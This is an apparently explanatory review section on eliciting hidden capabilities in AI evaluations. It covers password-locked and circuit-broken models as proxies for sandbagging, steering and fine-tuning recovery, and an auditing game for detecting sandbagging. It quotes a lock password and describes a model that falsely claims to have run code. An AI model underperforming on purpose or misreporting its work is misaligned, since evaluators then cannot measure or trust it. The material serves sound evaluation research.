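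A search can also change only the parts of the set-up that its designers let it change. GEPA could rewrite the instructions for the ReAct scaffold on GAIA indefinitely without adding the missing search tool. Kim and colleagues limited their HotpotQA scaffolds to four calls to the model and two searches per question, so they couldn't have discovered whether a third search would help. None of these methods fine-tunes the model under test, although METR counts fine-tuning as part of basic elicitation. People still have to decide which tools, budgets and kinds of training to include, and an expensive but narrow search can make a weak test look thorough.

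No AI developer or safety institute appears to have published a test for dangerous abilities that relies on such a search. The nearest example is an experiment by Wei and colleagues in which a model improved its own prompts and scaffold for InterCode's hacking puzzles. Attackers could use the same methods, and Lee and colleagues have released the scaffold that their search found for TerminalBench-2.

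A search could help answer METR's question of whether another team could easily do better. After tuning a set-up themselves, evaluators could spend a fixed sum on several automatic searches and run the best resulting scaffold on new tasks. A clear improvement would show that they had stopped tuning too early. If nothing improved, they could report how much they had spent without finding a better set-up, but this result would cover only the parts of the set-up that the searches could change.

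## Models with a known hidden ability as a test of elicitation

When a search finds no better set-up, evaluators can't tell whether the model has reached its limit or the search was too weak. They can test an elicitation method properly only on a model whose limit they know. Researchers have made such models by training them to do well on a task only when the prompt contains a password. They measure the model's score with the password, then see how close other methods come without it.

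If *L* is the score without the password, *P* the score with it and *E* the score after elicitation, the elicitation method has recovered (*E* − *L*)/(*P* − *L*) of the hidden ability. For example, if the password raises a score from 20% to 70% and the method raises it from 20% to 60%, the method has recovered 80% of the hidden ability. Researchers also use password-locked models as a rough stand-in for models that might underperform on purpose.

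### The first password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced the method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). For coding, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give good solutions when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model. The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!"

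They then fine-tuned the locked model on correct solutions to other problems, without the password. They repeated the experiment with maths, with explanations of what is wrong with code, and with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In a second set of experiments, they gave the model no solutions and only marked its answers right or wrong.

| Task | Fine-tuning on correct solutions | Training on marks alone |
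|---|---|---|
| Coding | One solution often recovers most of the ability | Recovers most of it |
| Maths | One solution often recovers most of the ability | Fails if the locked model is too weak to start with |
| Explaining errors in code | A few examples help a lot, but 512 still fall short of the password score | Recovers most of it |
| MMLU | Needs a few hundred examples | No result |

MMLU probably needs more examples because each answer is only a single letter. A full solution to a coding problem gives the model much more to learn from and is harder to memorise.

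The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked model on solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, it did better than Llama but often stayed far below its score with the password, however many solutions they used. This is a problem for tests of dangerous abilities, because people may be unable to write examples as good as the model's best work. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for some dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude, which makes a low score on those tests less reassuring.

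Training on marks avoids this limit but takes many more attempts. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions per round and the researchers trained it on the best 64, so fifty rounds required 32,000 marked solutions. The method also needs some early successes. A locked model that imitated the 1-billion-parameter model solved too few maths problems for the training to get started.

### Worked examples and other prompts

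*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, ICML 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and with steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. It used ordinary password-locked models and a tougher kind called circuit-broken models. Ordinary locking trains only the model's answers, while circuit-breaking also trains its internal activity to differ when the password is missing.

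On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability of both kinds of model, while steering failed. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Combining methods seemed to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can use it.

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) later tested several methods on the same two kinds of model. They made each kind from both a base Mistral model and a version trained to follow instructions.

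| Method | Password-locked, base (% correct) | Password-locked, instruct (% correct) | Circuit-broken, base (% correct) | Circuit-broken, instruct (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Starting the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |

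The table doesn't include the models' scores with the password, so it can't show how much of the ability each method recovered. But guessing among four options would give 25%, so worked examples apparently barely helped the circuit-broken models.

An ordinary lock can fail on prompts unlike those used to train it, so whether a prompt works depends partly on what the lock's makers anticipated. If the training prompts contained no worked examples, a model shown five correct answers may be most likely to continue with correct answers. But Greenblatt and colleagues included a correctly answered example in their MMLU training prompts, so their model learned to answer badly even after seeing one.

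Circuit-breaking disturbs the processing of any prompt without the password, so adding examples to the prompt may not be enough. Starting the model's answer with a phrase that commits it to answering correctly seems to overcome the disturbance in the base version. This didn't work in the instruct version, and the reason isn't clear from these results.

The poor results for fine-tuning on the ordinary locked models conflict with the earlier studies. In their main experiments, Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on only four examples, far fewer than Greenblatt and colleagues needed for multiple-choice questions. If they also used four here, the table shows what fine-tuning achieves with very little data. The results also varied a lot between runs, and the 28.2% figure has a standard deviation of 17 points.

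### Why steering failed, and when it works

To steer a model, researchers record its internal activity in two conditions, such as with and without the password, and find the direction in which the two differ. They usually then add a fixed amount in that direction. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, instead set the activity to the value it has when the model answers correctly:

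*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *t*\**v*

Here *h* is the model's activity at one layer, *v* is the direction (with length 1), and *t*\* is the value to copy. The formula replaces the activity's value in that direction with *t*\*.

In one small Qwen model, the value was about −28 without the password and +68 with it. Accuracy stayed low until the researchers had raised the value to roughly +31, about 61% of the way, and then rose sharply. Adding 30 would bring the value only to about +2 and barely change accuracy, so a tester who tried it could easily conclude that steering doesn't work.

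Setting the value recovered 94–101% of the hidden ability in eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning did. But Le and colleagues took *t*\* from recordings of the model with its password, which an evaluator wouldn't have. Without the password, the method recovered only about 28% on questions about hazardous knowledge. The 94–101% recovery shows that the ability is easy to reach once evaluators have a few examples of the model using it, but the method doesn't supply those examples.

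It also failed on a circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built, where fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. On the circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, steering seemed to recover 89% when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35%. This may be why prompting worked on multiple-choice questions but not on code, since a model with disturbed processing can still produce one correct letter, but a program needs hundreds of correct tokens in a row.

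### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. The amount of training data gives some indication of which happened. If training on one solved maths problem lets a model solve thousands of others, the model must have had most of the necessary knowledge already, because one solution can't contain it. A few thousand solutions, though, might well teach the skill.

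*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes this distinction in terms of information. A latent ability may need very little data to bring out, while a model that lacks the ability has to learn it from the training examples. The two cases can look identical before training because the model fails in both.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard the distinction is in practice. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of them locked, and the other had to find the locked ones. The second team classified one of the five correctly using prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, and two when it could also fine-tune the models.

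Fine-tuning on a single correct solution brought out the hidden ability of both locked models, though for one of them only in tests after the game. One model was locked only on hacking tasks, which the researchers tested with puzzles from InterCode, the benchmark on which Palisade got large gains. The password raised this model's score by 13 points, but fine-tuning on one solution raised it by about 35, so fine-tuning did more than bring out the hidden ability.

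The extra 22 points could mean that the solution taught the model something, such as how to use its tools properly, or that the password score wasn't the model's real limit. That score comes from one configuration, so even the "known" ceiling is a lower bound on what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues also kept whichever stage of the fine-tuning scored best on the test itself, which would inflate the gain somewhat.

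Training on one solution also improved ordinary models that had not been locked. Two of them gained 10 points on reasoning or science questions. At noughts and crosses, most of the models rose to nearly 100% because their opponent always played the same way, so a single example taught them moves they could copy.

A newer method may help distinguish what a model could already do from what it learns during fine-tuning. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train only a small, randomly chosen share of the weights that fine-tuning would normally adjust. A model should need less adjustment to repeat something it already does in some situations than to learn something new.

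Kane and colleagues tried this on a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the adjustable weights on examples of this behaviour brought it to 64% of the level that training all of them produced. The same figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search had never found in the model. Training all the weights taught the model all three behaviours, which removed the difference. They studied behaviours rather than abilities, though, and abilities such as hacking or chemistry may not work the same way. They also haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

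### From locked models to ordinary ones

An ability that researchers have just locked may be unusually easy to recover, because they often train the model to be good at the task first and the lock may then change it only slightly. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with models that applied sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that got it afterwards. Even so, they didn't need much, but these were toy models with 18 million parameters.

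An undeveloped ability could be much harder to bring out than a complete skill locked behind a password. A model may have read a great deal of chemistry without ever having practised planning an experiment, and a single example may not help it much. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore think their results are less informative about ordinary under-elicitation than about deliberately hidden abilities.

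Other ordinary failures are easier to fix than a trained-in lock. Nobody trained GPT-4o to resist a fixed reply format, and adding one helped Palisade's agent solve eight more puzzles. How badly prompting fails on a circuit-broken model is therefore a poor guide to how well prompting works on a model with a bad scaffold.

Even two artificial ways of suppressing an ability can differ a lot inside the model. Le and colleagues compared models they had fine-tuned to answer badly with models they had instructed to answer badly. The internal direction that restored performance in the instructed models recovered almost nothing in the fine-tuned ones. An elicitation method's success against one kind of suppression is therefore weak evidence that it will work against another, and even weaker evidence that it will overcome whatever limits an ordinary model.

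### When evaluators can change only prompts and tools

Of the tasks described here, only the InterCode puzzles and noughts and crosses had the models use tools, and neither test compared different tools or scaffolds. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much a better tool or scaffold would add. They provide more evidence about prompts, and it mostly suggests that prompts do poorly at bringing out a hidden ability.

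In the auditing game, the searchers tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts. One locked model gained less from these prompts than some ordinary models did. Even prompts that should have made no difference, such as Bible verses, sometimes raised an ordinary model's score. Whether a model's score jumps after a change of prompt is therefore poor evidence of whether it has a hidden ability.

The best prompt also varies between models. Niyigaba and colleagues gave five worked examples to models they had instructed to answer MMLU questions wrongly. Qwen3-32B's score rose from about 27% to 73%, but a Mistral model's fell from about 24% to 16%. Evaluators without access to fine-tuning should at least try methods that work in different ways, including writing the start of the model's answer for it where the interface allows this.

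Evaluators could also practise on a locked version of a similar model to learn how much their usual prompts miss. This is informative only if the lock is hard to bypass with prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their locked models are a poor test of prompting, because they made no special effort to make the models resist it.

If a decision depends on a model being unable to do something, the evaluators' best option is to ask the developer to fine-tune it on a few correct solutions and let them test the result. Taylor and colleagues recommend training on the task being tested. Training on other tasks worked on their broadly locked model but not on the one locked only for hacking, and training the models not to refuse requests did not unlock either. For a dangerous task, someone would therefore first have to produce at least one good solution.
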